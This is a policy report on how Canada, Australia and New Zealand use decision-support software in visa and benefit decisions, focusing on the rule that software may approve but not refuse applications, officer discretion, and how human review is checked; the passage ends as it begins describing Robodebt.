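# Human review of government AI decision support: limits on automated refusal and the role of officer discretion

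## What does an officer decide, and what does a decision-support tool do?

Many governments now use software to help decide the large numbers of applications they receive for visas, benefits and permits. Commonly, the software can approve a routine application, or part of one, but every refusal must come from an officer, the official with legal authority to grant or refuse applications. A refusal bar is a rule that software may never refuse an application. Its strong form also forbids software to recommend refusal. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) follows the strong form. Its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer.

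The rule protects an applicant only if the officer who refuses the application has looked at it and formed a view of it. How likely that is depends partly on what the decision involves and partly on what software has done to the file before the officer opens it.

### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose a retired teacher in Nairobi wants to spend six weeks with her daughter in Toronto. She applies for a visitor visa, formally called a temporary resident visa, and sends bank statements and her daughter's invitation. She pays $100, plus $85 for fingerprints and a photograph, the rates IRCC (2025) gave in a briefing binder for its minister.

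Under IRCC's intake instructions, *Temporary resident* (2023), officers begin with a clerical check. They confirm that the applicant completed and signed the forms and paid the right fee, search for existing records on her, and determine whether she still needs to provide biometrics. According to the Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), the department returns incomplete applications. Almost none of this calls for judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* therefore excludes software that only looks for blank mandatory fields from the federal rules on automated decisions.

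Eligibility is harder. Under section 179 of the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations* (2002), an officer "shall issue" the visa if an examination establishes that the applicant meets a list of conditions. Several are matters of fact, such as holding a usable passport, but one is a prediction that the teacher will leave Canada by the end of her authorised stay. Because of the word "shall", an officer who finds every condition met cannot refuse her on a bad feeling. The officer exercises discretion earlier, in deciding whether her evidence establishes that she will go home.

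Under IRCC's *Temporary residents* guidance on eligibility and admissibility, officers consider whether the trip's purpose is plausible and its length reasonable, who is paying, and whether the applicant has travelled before and has a job, property or family at home. Even strong ties may not be enough, because officers should also consider whether economic or political conditions at home make the applicant's prospects unstable. The guidance doesn't assign weights to these factors or set a sufficient bank balance, so two careful officers could read the same file and disagree. Officers must still read each file. In IRCC's *Temporary residents* guidance on dual intent (applicants who hope to visit now and immigrate later), the department warns that a refusal may survive a legal challenge only when it rests on information about the specific application.

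IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for the parliamentary immigration committee, reports that the vast majority of applicants refused temporary resident visas had not satisfied an officer that they would leave Canada. The refusal rate for these visas was 51% for 2025 to date, up from 39% in 2023. Singh (2026) reports in *Canada Visitor Visa Approvals Jump In 2026, But Not For Everyone* that approvals have since risen, with 816,745 in the first eight months of 2026.

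Admissibility is a separate question, since Canada can bar even someone who would certainly go home. The grounds include security, criminality, health and misrepresentation. Matching the teacher's fingerprints against police and immigration records is mechanical, but working out what an old foreign conviction amounts to under Canadian law requires judgement. If the first screening finds risk indicators, the department refers her to security partners such as the Canada Border Services Agency, who investigate and send back a recommendation. An officer with doubts can interview her or send a procedural fairness letter, which sets out the concern and gives her a chance to answer it.

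If the officer approves the application, the teacher sends in her passport and the department puts a visa in it. If the officer refuses, she gets a letter. Even then, a designated official may issue a temporary resident permit if the circumstances justify one. The visa officer was weighing facts that no rule settles, but this official has fuller discretion and chooses between outcomes. For a refusal, IRCC's *Temporary residents* (2022), its overview of refusals, instructs the officer to record the circumstances of the application, the process followed, any representations from the applicant or her lawyer, and detailed reasons. If she goes to the Federal Court, the officer has to hand over those notes.

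Political scientists call officials in this position street-level bureaucrats. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, applied the term to teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that policy is made in their offices as much as in legislatures. They have too many cases and too little time, so they invent routines for handling people in categories, and those routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Lipsky acknowledged that the results at worst included favouritism and stereotyping, but he still thought that society was not ready to hand decisions about people to machines.

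Canadian visa officers fit the description well. The sociologist Vic Satzewich studied them through 128 interviews with staff at eleven overseas visa offices. In a review of his book *Points of Entry*, Ley (2016) reports that one officer handling temporary visas said she had to finish an application in three minutes. Interviewing a doubtful applicant took time that counted against the office's targets, and a refusal might end in court, so Satzewich concluded that any bias ran towards approval. The three-minute figure is one officer's account from more than a decade ago and doesn't establish how long officers spend today, but it describes hurried reading before the department introduced its first visa-sorting models in 2018. The same pressure could push officers towards refusal wherever refusing becomes quicker.

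### What software can do along the way

A decision-support tool is software that sorts, scores, flags, summarises or recommends in a case that an officer decides. Some systems also decide part of the case automatically. The table gives illustrative examples of where each function could be used in the teacher's application, though a refusal bar would rule some of them out.

| Function | Possible use in the teacher's application | What it leaves to the officer |
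|---|---|---|
| Sort | After intake, sends her file to a queue for simple or complex cases | The whole assessment |
| Flag | During eligibility, marks a bank statement for verification | Whether the statement is genuine, and whether it matters |
| Score | Gives a number for the risk that she overstays | How much weight the number deserves |
| Summarise | Reduces her documents to half a page | Whether the half page omits something important |
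| Recommend | Proposes approval or refusal | Whether to agree |
| Decide | Approves her eligibility outright | Any remaining part, such as admissibility |

Sorting cases is sometimes harmless. When Britain had to process millions of residency applications from Europeans after Brexit, an automated system sent the more complex ones to more senior caseworkers. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, also used a tool that sorted couples who planned to marry into green and red categories, and a red result could lead to interviews and house visits. Officials called both "triage". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, argues that the shared word hides a legal difference, and proposes "automated suspicion" for tools of the second kind. This complaint is fair, because marking someone as a suspect does more than decide who reads their file.

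How a tool produces its output also matters. In the simplest case, people write the rules by hand. Canada's electronic travel authorization is a light online check for air travellers who don't need a visa. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, it uses "if-then" rules of this kind, which approve an application if it meets the stated conditions.

For visitor visas, senior managers at IRCC approved a plan in 2017 to generate if-then rules with machine learning, a technique in which software finds patterns in data without step-by-step instructions. Roughly, a model searches officers' past decisions for combinations of facts that tended to go with approval, and the department uses the results to design rules for new applications. Once in service, these rules work like handwritten ones and always give the same answer to the same facts. But a manager who wrote a rule by hand can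 explain why she chose it, whereas a rule derived from past decisions carries forward what earlier officers did, including their mistakes. Records of past approvals also show only that an officer was satisfied, not whether the traveller went home.

Rules of either origin also change who exercises discretion. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, observed that street-level officials had vanished from some large agencies, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Someone still has to decide how much travel history is enough for automatic approval, but that person now decides it once for thousands of applicants, without meeting any of them.

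Generative AI, which writes text in response to a prompt, has no such rule for an officer to read. If it summarizes the teacher's file twice, the first summary may emphasize her pension and the second her daughter's address. It is hard to tell whether IRCC allows generative AI to support decisions. In its question-period briefing, IRCC rules out generative AI tools "such as ChatGPT" in support of decisions on applications, then lists generative AI "for creating summaries" among the technologies it uses. The minister's press secretary has said that AI tools help by generating summaries for officers, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*.

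### Deciding, reviewing and supervising

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three different jobs. In one, the officer decides each case. The teacher's file comes with a score or a summary, but the officer reads the evidence, and there is no outcome until the officer picks one. In another, the system reaches a decision and an officer reviews it. The work is different because the officer starts with an answer and has to look for something wrong with it. The Government of Canada lists both arrangements as covered by its directive.

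A person may also supervise the system without seeing individual cases, by watching approval rates, testing samples and changing a rule when something looks wrong. Electronic travel authorizations largely work this way. The system approves most of them within minutes, and officers see only the ones it sets aside. In its strategy, IRCC promises that its AI systems "never run autonomously" and that staff supervise them. Because that promise is about systems, it can be true even when nobody has opened a particular file.

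One visa application can involve more than one of these jobs. Software might approve the teacher's eligibility while an officer decides her admissibility and an analytics team monitors the rules. An official could then truthfully say that a human made the final decision, although no human had considered whether she would go home. Few people would object to this if she were approved, but the bar on automated refusals is supposed to prevent it if she is refused.

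### Errors, and what a signature proves

An officer could make two kinds of mistake in the teacher's case. A wrongful grant gives a visa to someone who does not meet the conditions, as when an officer approves her although her own documents show that she has arranged to stay and work. A wrongful refusal denies a visa to someone who does meet them, as when an officer overlooks her husband and house and turns her down for weak ties to Kenya. Both are judged on the evidence, so if she overstays after an officer has fairly weighed a convincing file, the result is bad but the grant was not necessarily wrongful.

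Software can contribute to either mistake by influencing the person who uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it does not flag. For example, an officer might accept a forged bank letter because the fraud tool raised no alert. Selective adherence means following a tool's advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group. An officer who distrusts young single men might act on a risk flag against one of them but dismiss the same flag against a retired couple. Neither tendency has been established for officials in general. Palmiotto cites research showing that people tend to follow algorithmic suggestions, but also a contrary study of Dutch civil servants, who were more alert to algorithmic bias because of a national scandal over childcare benefits.

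Outsiders can see almost none of this. The standard text in IRCC's *Refusal letter* begins "I have completed my assessment of your application", whatever the officer did. The grounds for refusal are also partly standard text. IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2022) describes set paragraphs that officers select in the case system. An officer may have read every page before choosing this wording, so it doesn't show that the review was careless, but it is also little evidence that the review was careful. Since July 29, 2025, most refused visitors have also received the officer's decision note, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, although the department may remove parts of it.

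Immigration lawyers say officers now give thinner reasons for refusals. Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, told The Canadian Press that an officer refused her client a visitor visa because the client's family ties in Canada suggested that she would overstay. The woman's partner is Canadian, but her children, relatives and friends are all in the Philippines. Reddy thinks nobody properly reviewed the file. She may well be right, but the case doesn't prove that software was involved, since a rushed officer can make the same mistake unaided. Global News also reports that immigration cases filed in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation. The department blames several other factors and says trained officers make every refusal after a full human review.

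The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that many refused applicants cannot tell whether automated sorting was used on their file. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study by University of Toronto researchers, compared the department's published impact assessment of its visitor visa sorting system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The department emphasized transparency and safeguards in its assessment, while applicants pieced together explanations from one another's cases. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and their theories about the system may be wrong.

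An officer's signature on a refusal establishes who is legally responsible for it, but does not by itself show that the officer judged the case. The bar on automated refusals depends on whether the officer weighed the evidence and could have decided the other way.

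## How does Canada's visa system approve cases automatically but leave refusals to officers?

Since January 2022, IRCC has used computer models to sort all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software, which can't refuse applications, approves eligibility when an application looks routine, leaving an officer to check only admissibility. Otherwise an officer decides both.

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, cites research by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill, who found that IRCC had been developing a system since 2014 to weigh an application's merits and signs of fraud, then recommend acceptance or refusal. The system that went into service automates approvals but leaves refusals to officers.

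### Where the rules come from

IRCC began with applications from China. McEvenue and Mann (2021) explain in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* that visitor visas suited a first trial because many applications were simple, the volume was growing quickly and online forms supplied good data. They also considered the stakes lower than in permanent residence or humanitarian cases. When they first wrote the paper in 2019, McEvenue was a policy director at IRCC and Mann was a lawyer at Justice Canada.

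That last reason is weaker than it seems. Nalbandian points out that an applicant may be trying to reach a dying relative. Tao's law thesis *Fair Process* (2025), which draws on internal files released under access-to-information law, adds that some people need a visitor visa to reach Canada and claim asylum.

The department's data scientists trained the model on more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between January 2015 and December 2017. They were looking for combinations of facts that had led officers to approve almost every application. According to Tao, they used a decision-tree algorithm called C5.0. It divides past applications by a fact about the applicant, such as whether she has visited Canada before, then divides each group by another fact, and continues until most applications in each group have the same outcome. Analysts can write the path to each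 final group as an if-then rule.

IRCC set a 99% threshold for automatic approval, meaning that officers had approved nearly all the past applications that fitted the rules. The China model had 5 rules for identifying applications to approve automatically and 159 for sorting the rest.

Although the model can't refuse anyone, it seems to have been trained on refusals too. Nalbandian describes training data drawn from approved applications, but McEvenue and Mann refer to all final decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* supports McEvenue and Mann's account, describing a 2018 review in which the National Research Council, a federal research agency, discussed how to handle refusals, which were a relatively small class in the data.

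The council's reviewers praised the method and suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept decision trees because people can follow their logic. Someone who had worked on the project told Nalbandian that a more opaque algorithm would not have performed much better.

People also review the rules before IRCC uses them. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that lawyers look for problems under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, migration officers check that rules are relevant to the programme, and data analysts check that they group cases sensibly. The system can't add or change rules on its own.

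In the original pilot, visa officers signed off on each rule for automatic approval. A Director General, a senior manager, then formally approved the rules and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued, without having read the applications. Outsiders can't judge how well the rules are vetted, because IRCC keeps them secret to prevent fraud.

### What happens to an application

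The first filter is a set of "officer rules" that experienced officers wrote by hand. The rules pick out applications that need a person's attention, for example because of a possible criminal record or because a child travelling alone needs a consent letter. An officer reviews those applications in full.

The model sorts the remaining applications into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest, such as those from returning visitors with a good travel history, and software approves their eligibility. Applications of medium complexity go into Tier 2 and the most complex into Tier 3. Officers decide both eligibility and admissibility for Tiers 2 and 3, without further processing by the model.

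IRCC began using models to sort applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for the rest of the world. Before then, no model would have sorted the retired teacher's application from Nairobi. If she visited her daughter five years ago and went home on time, software might now approve her eligibility before anyone opens her file. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives some people the department had approved to visit in the past ten years as an example of routine applicants. If this is her first trip, an officer is more likely to weigh her pension and her ties to Kenya.

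Officers can still refuse Tier 1 applicants. They screen them for security and criminality, make the final decision, and can overturn the software's finding on eligibility. But Nalbandian reports that IRCC instructs officers not to reopen eligibility unless the admissibility check or the passport reveals something that affects it. She worries that this encourages officers to accept the model's approvals without being sure of them. Her concern is reasonable, though the instruction also produces much of the time saving by keeping officers from repeating the automated step.

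By the time McEvenue and Mann wrote, the system had sorted more than 160,000 applications and approved the eligibility of more than 55,000, about a third. IRCC told the parliamentary committee in 2022 that it could assess eligibility 87% faster in simple cases. That figure covers one step for the easiest applicants, and the gain in total waiting time may be much smaller. Tao cites a 2023 federal audit of permanent residence applications that examined a similar system for spouses already in Canada. He reads it as showing only a minor difference in processing times between automated and manual cases.

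IRCC has since extended the approach to other programmes, including sponsorship of spouses from abroad and extensions for visitors already in Canada. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), IRCC reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. That total presumably includes applications the system sent to an officer, so it can't be read as the number approved automatically.

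### The wording of the refusal bar

McEvenue and Mann state the rule as "There are no auto-refusals." When IRCC extended the system to every country, it announced that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications" (IRCC, 2022). This wording also rules out advising officers to refuse, which the shorter version would allow.

The later wording covers more than visitor visas. IRCC's question-period briefing, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), states that none of the department's automated systems "can refuse an application, nor can they recommend a refusal to an officer". The briefing has a 2025 reference number but dates from February 2026. The AI strategy similarly says, "Tools do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications." Elsewhere in the strategy, IRCC makes a narrower commitment that it has no autonomous AI agents or "intelligent automation" systems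 that can refuse applications. That commitment does not mention recommendations, so the broader wording is the better guide to the department's position.

The bar on automated refusals is a departmental policy. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows automated systems to make decisions and doesn't distinguish approvals from refusals. IRCC could therefore drop the policy without asking Parliament to change that section, although other rules would still apply, including the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), an immigration law firm, argues that stating the policy formally in the strategy at least creates a public benchmark, so the department should have to justify any retreat from it.

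It is less clear what counts as recommending a refusal. Since 2023, IRCC has used the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which searches for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that applicants had tried to misuse the department's programmes, for instance with fraudulent documents. The department uses these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. It says the results don't go directly to the officers who decide individual cases, and that a two-step human process guards against refusals based only on a flag. This is compatible with the rule against automated refusals, but the software still helps determine which applicants face closer scrutiny.

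### What officers know about cases the tool did not approve

IRCC trains officers not to treat a tool's failure to approve an application as a reason to refuse it. When people in Canada apply to extend a visit, officers do approve most of the cases the tool passes to them, according to the department.

Past decisions on visitor visa applications from China may support the same conclusion. Tao reports that IRCC built Tier 3 of the China model around a 40% refusal rate. If this means that officers had refused about 40% of the past applications that fit Tier 3, then most applicants had received visas even in the most difficult tier.

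The refusal rate for visitor visas has risen since then. IRCC's *PACP* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, gives an overall rate of 30% for 2018, and by 2025 it was 51%. Because the software removes the safest applications first, the refusal rate among those left for a full review was almost certainly higher. Officers who assessed eligibility in 2025 were probably refusing more of these applications than they approved. The training is still correct, because a high average refusal rate doesn't justify refusing any particular person, but officers' daily experience may lead them to think otherwise.

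Officially, officers don't see the tier. *Is This Not Enough?* reports that, under IRCC's published impact assessment, officers don't know the triage rules and receive no information about the system's analysis. This is stricter than the lightest form of AI involvement on McEvenue and Mann's scale, in which the decision-maker learns how complex the case is.

In practice, as Tao observes, an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the file is in Tier 2 or 3. The inference is sometimes wrong, because the department mixes a sample of Tier 1 files into this work as a quality check. On the 2019 figures, and assuming a 10% sample, an officer who assumed that the software had not approved the application would have been right about 95% of the time.

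Officers would find it harder to tell Tier 2 from Tier 3. But IRCC also says that its tools sort applications into bins, which it then assigns to officers with suitable experience, so an officer who receives only applications from the hardest bin might guess how they were sorted.

### Chinook

The triage models determine whether an officer has to assess eligibility. Chinook, which critics often confuse with these models, is a tool built on Microsoft Excel that affects how officers read and process the applications they receive. IRCC introduced it in 2018 and, according to Tao, extended it to all offices in July 2019.

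Chinook copies information from application forms and displays many applicants together on one screen. Officers can write working notes there and complete administrative steps in batches. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* classifies Chinook as a processing aid that has no rules and does not sort applications, make decisions or recommend them.

IRCC also says that Chinook contains no AI, but Tao writes that one module uses AI to generate case notes. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on a departmental affidavit, explains that officers can create "risk indicators" and word flags to identify applications that may raise concerns. Tao reports that the Treasury Board Secretariat, which administers the federal rules on automated decisions, told IRCC that the risk flags might amount to automated decision-making. IRCC lists an impact assessment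 of Chinook as in progress.

Unlike the triage models, Chinook also speeds up refusals, by supplying standard refusal notes. When officers open the program, they see a warning that it doesn't replace reading documents and that they should write their own note if the standard text doesn't match their reasons. This doesn't breach the bar on automated refusals, since the officer is supposed to reach a decision before choosing the text. But the bar doesn't set a minimum time for officers to spend on a file. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, pointed New Canadian Media to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, compared with the three-minute target a visa officer once described.

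It is difficult to reconstruct how an officer used Chinook. Tao reports that IRCC deletes its spreadsheets daily and that they aren't part of the permanent case record. Applicants challenging refusals have repeatedly raised the program in the Federal Court.

### When software made the final approval

Most of IRCC's automated systems automate only the eligibility step. Under the Canada-Ukraine authorization for emergency travel, a temporary programme, software approved eligibility, recorded that the person was admissible and made the final approval for some applications. Officers wrote all the rules, without machine learning, and IRCC built them into its ordinary case-management system. The project covered some temporary resident visas and work permits, according to the Open Government Portal, which carries the impact assessment that IRCC released in January 2023.

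Officers make every refusal, but software approved visas for applicants under the Ukraine programme. This contradicts IRCC's statement to the parliamentary committee in March 2022 that officers "always make the final decision on all temporary resident visa applications". The department also told New Canadian Media in 2026 that its tools don't make or alter decisions, yet its own website lists nine systems under the heading "Automated decision making".

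The programme also suggests that the officer's role in admissibility is a policy choice. Software can record that an applicant is admissible if IRCC is willing to accept the risk for that applicant's group. IRCC accepts a similar risk for electronic travel authorizations, where software gives some applicants final approval on both eligibility and admissibility.

A ban on automated refusals also takes much less staff time to run when refusals are rare. In 2018, the department approved 3,943,626 electronic travel authorizations and refused 35,371. It refused 717,113 temporary resident visas in the same year. If a person must make every refusal, officers have to make about twenty times as many for visas as for travel authorizations, and each visa refusal should involve a judgement about the applicant's finances, family and plans.

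### Approvals get a blind check, but what about the rest?

Nalbandian describes a daily check of the model's approvals, in which officers assess 10% of Tier 1 applications in full without knowing that the model has found the applicants eligible. IRCC then compares the officers' decisions with the model's. McEvenue and Mann report that officers agreed with the model 99.5% of the time, and Nalbandian found that agreement had stayed at 99% up to February 2020. IRCC told Parliament in 2022 that it still sent a percentage of these cases for full human review.

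Officers don't know the model's answer, so they can't copy it, which makes this a much better test than asking them to confirm an approval. Still, a high score is to be expected, because IRCC designed Tier 1 to contain applications that officers nearly always approve. The score also measures agreement with officers, who may be wrong. If the 0.5% disagreement rate held across the first 55,000 automated approvals, officers would not have approved about 275 of those applications.

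The department also feeds information back into the system when visitors it approved violate the terms of their stay. This feedback and the daily sample can show that the rules for automatic approval are too generous, but not that an officer wrongly refused someone. The daily sample contains only Tier 1 cases, and the department cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have left on time.

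IRCC's published descriptions of the system mention no equivalent blind test for applications that the model did not approve. The department does monitor how many applications enter each tier every day, and Meurrens Law obtained its record of approval rates by tier from the launch to January 2020. The impact assessment also refers to bias testing and a log of cases in which people overrode the system, but *Is This Not Enough?* notes that IRCC has not published many of these materials. If officers refuse more people in one tier than another, approval rates can't show whether those applicants had weaker cases or whether the sorting influenced the officers.

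Officers already review all of these applications, so the department could fairly say it doesn't need to sample them to check that software isn't deciding alone. But nobody tests the officers' decisions by comparing refusals with a second, independent judgement. IRCC could do this by giving a random sample of refused applications to other officers who don't know the outcome. It could also randomly move some Tier 3 applications into the Tier 2 workload and see whether officers refuse fewer of them.

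Undetected wrongful refusals could also affect later applicants. The National Research Council endorsed retraining the models every three months. If officers have been too harsh on a certain kind of applicant, and IRCC trains the next version on their decisions, the model will be less likely to approve similar applicants automatically. More of them will then go to an officer for a full review, and the officer can refuse them.

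## Why do public bodies allow automated approval but not automated refusal?

Australia has a rule similar to Canada's. Its Department of Home Affairs has used computers to assess parts of visa applications for more than twenty years, and in some programmes, including student visas, the process can end in a grant. But a spokesperson told The Koala News, which covers international education, that visa officers make every refusal and that this is "never undertaken through computer-assisted processing". The department also uses "risk settings" to decide how much scrutiny a group of applications receives. Its *AI Transparency Statement* (2025) promises human monitoring of AI output in general terms but does not mention the rule on refusals.

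Immigration New Zealand, the government's visa agency, has a similar rule for ADEPT, its visa processing platform. In *Accredited Employer Work Visa*, a memo to a board that reviews the agency's use of data, Melville (2022) explained that ADEPT could approve applications that needed no manual assessment, but immigration officers would make every decision to decline. For work visas, she proposed more limited automation, in which software would clear most identity, health and character checks when nothing adverse had come up, and officers would still look at every applicant's qualifications and job offer.

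New Zealand's bar on automated refusal has exceptions. Immigration New Zealand's *A21 Automated electronic decision making*, an instruction that took effect in May 2022, allows software to refuse an electronic travel authority or an interim visa, which keeps someone lawfully in the country while they wait for a decision on another application. For visitor visas, the instruction mentions only finding that the applicant meets the requirements and granting the visa. But its opening clause allows software to refuse visas in general, so leaving out visitor visa refusals looks like a policy choice.

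New Zealand doesn't let software refuse a tourist's visa, but its welfare ministry has no such bar on stopping a sick person's benefit. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) describes software that asks a client for a new medical certificate and stops her benefit if she neither sends one nor gives a good reason in time. A law passed in May 2026 lets the ministry automate "any decision" under specified provisions, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry's current standard, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), guarantees human review of an automated decision only when the client challenges it.

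### Reasons for treating refusals differently

Karen Bishop, a general manager at Immigration New Zealand, gave a practical reason in a report by the public broadcaster RNZ, *INZ introducing automated decision-making in $336m overhaul* (2025). Software approves an application by checking that the applicant meets every criterion. If the applicant seems not to meet one, a person has to find out whether that is true or ask for more information.

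Bishop's reason is better than it may sound. A rule for automated approval only has to pick out some of the people who clearly qualify, so someone who fails it may still qualify. The retired teacher from Nairobi could fail one simply because this is her first trip. An agency that wanted to automate refusals would need separate rules to pick out people who clearly don't qualify. Such rules are hard to write when the test is whether someone will go home, but easy when the test is whether they have a passport, so Bishop's reason doesn't support a bar on every automated refusal.

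A wrongful refusal also harms one person, who may have no good way to undo it. RNZ's *Call for accountability on 'flawed' immigration visa decisions* (2026) reports that people who apply for temporary visas from outside New Zealand can't appeal. They can complain, but the complaints process doesn't examine whether the decision was correct. They can also go to the High Court, which is expensive, or reapply and pay the NZ$341 visitor visa fee again. These options come too late for someone who has already missed a family wedding. An agency that wrongly grants a visa can at least try to cancel it.

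But this is a reason to take more care over refusals, and it supports a human decision only if officers catch mistakes that software would make. It also applies at least as strongly when an agency takes away something a person already has, which Australia's rule on refusing applications doesn't cover. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, who had won an appeal over his application for a protection visa. A second division of the tribunal then found that it had no jurisdiction over him, because the first had already dealt with his case. Home Affairs recorded that finding but not the reason for it, and its system automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work.

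Mr D's employer suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months. The department turned down two applications for a new bridging visa, although it held the tribunal decisions that would have exposed the mistake. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and it agreed to apologise.

Refusals also bring procedural duties. Canadian officers may have to send a procedural fairness letter and must record detailed reasons. New Zealand's *Immigration Act 2009* requires the agency to give reasons when it refuses certain people. A person should read an applicant's defence, since it may raise a point that no rule anticipated. But these duties can't fully explain New Zealand's practice, because under Melville's memo an officer would decide every refusal, while only applicants already in the country would get a chance to comment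 on damaging information.

Software can also carry out a basic version of a hearing. The welfare ministry's system, for example, requests a medical certificate and waits for a reply. The fairness of this process depends on who has to respond. Ministry officials acknowledged that some disabled people may find it hard to reply in time, and said staff could extend the deadline.

People challenge refusals rather than approvals. An applicant who gets her visa has no reason to go to court, and a stranger who thinks she shouldn't have it usually can't. An agency that expects to defend its refusals will want an officer who can explain them. This motive is partly self-protective, which doesn't make it a bad one, but it would give agencies the least reason to protect people who cannot appeal. Stewart Dalley, an immigration lawyer, asked RNZ what incentive an officer has to make a proper decision if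 she knows that nobody can review it. If he is right, an officer's decision is worth less to applicants who cannot appeal, even though they depend on it most.

Finally, people expect somebody to answer for a refusal. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, CCS Disability Action's response to the new welfare law, objects that the ministry itself decides which benefit decisions are simple enough to automate. It adds that telling someone a machine made the decision doesn't help if she can't challenge it. The response comes from one campaigning group, so it isn't a measure of public opinion.

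An agency can make someone accountable for a decision they never considered. The welfare ministry's standard requires it to tell each client who is accountable for an automated decision. Immigration New Zealand's *E7.2 Automated processing and granting* (2022), an instruction the agency has since archived, treated an automated decision as an immigration officer's decision for all purposes.

### When is a human check worth its cost?

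Agencies automate approvals largely because there are so many of them. *New Zealand clears 1 million visas in 2025* (Singh, 2026) reports that the country decided more than 470,000 visitor visa applications that year and approved 89%. In principle, software could make most of these decisions without refusing anyone.

The welfare ministry's estimates indicate roughly how much staff time checking approvals would take. More than 900,000 people receive its Winter Energy Payment, which software grants automatically. Officials calculated that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. With a five-day week, each would handle about 38 grants a day, or one every 13 minutes.

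A simple model shows when that sort of effort pays. Suppose software has decided a case and an agency is considering whether an officer should check it. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong, *L* the loss from each error, *c* the share of errors that the officer catches and *k* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*. The officer removes a share *c* of that loss, so the check is worthwhile when

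*c* × *p* × *L* > *k*

The figures below are invented, and each check costs $50.

| Automated decision | *p* | *L* | Expected loss per case | Share of errors the officer must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | Not worthwhile even at 100% |
| Refusal | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | More than 50% |
| Grant with a rare security disaster | 1% | $11,980 | $119.80 | More than about 42% |
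| Grant despite a risk alert | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | More than 25% |

An officer who checked ordinary grants and caught every error would prevent only $20 of harm for every $50 spent. A wrongful refusal does five times as much harm, so the same officer checking refusals would prevent $100. Checking refusals is therefore worth the money only if the officer catches more than half of the errors. One who caught 40% would prevent $40 of harm for every $50 spent. On these figures, a ban on automated refusal would waste money if the officers were inattentive.

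The third row shows how a security risk can reverse the result for grants. Suppose 99 out of every 100 wrongful grants cost $2,000 each, but the other admits someone who does $1 million of damage. The average loss rises to $11,980, and checking grants becomes worthwhile at a lower catch rate than checking refusals. This assumes the officer is as likely to catch the dangerous grant as an ordinary mistake. If she catches every ordinary mistake but misses the dangerous one, she saves less than $20 a case.

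Agencies seem to follow roughly this logic. New Zealand's archived instruction barred software from granting a visa to anyone with particular alerts, apparent health or character problems, or compliance action under way. An officer decided those cases. An alert raises *p*, and some alerts also raise *L*.

Assuming that *p* is the same for grants and refusals favours automated refusal. Officers apparently refused 40% of applicants in the hardest tier of Canada's China model, so software that refused everyone in that tier would have contradicted officers about 60% of the time. With *p* at 60% and *L* at $10,000, an officer would need to catch fewer than one error in a hundred to justify the check. No sensible agency would automate refusals that crudely, but the example shows how important it is to find a group of people who almost never qualify.

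The formula also leaves out the harm an officer can do by changing a correct decision. Suppose an officer checks automated approvals and wrongly refuses 1% of the people who qualify. If each wrongful refusal costs $10,000, these errors add $99 to the average cost of a case, about five times the expected loss from the software's own errors. This is a good reason not to have officers review easy approvals.

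The formula also doesn't distinguish between the agency, which pays for the check, and the applicant, who bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. An agency that considered only its own budget would check too few refusals, and a flat bar on automated refusal removes its option to skip those checks.

The welfare ministry has a person review a decision only after someone challenges it. This is cheaper because staff review fewer cases, but they catch only the errors that people contest. If 20% of those wrongly cut off complain and staff correct 90% of those errors, the ministry corrects 18% of all wrongful cutoffs and leaves the other 82% in place.

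### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of automating adverse decisions and leaving people to prove them wrong. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. Beach (2026) describes the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving compensation. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, she had to explain the difference. If she didn't, the government decided she owed it money.

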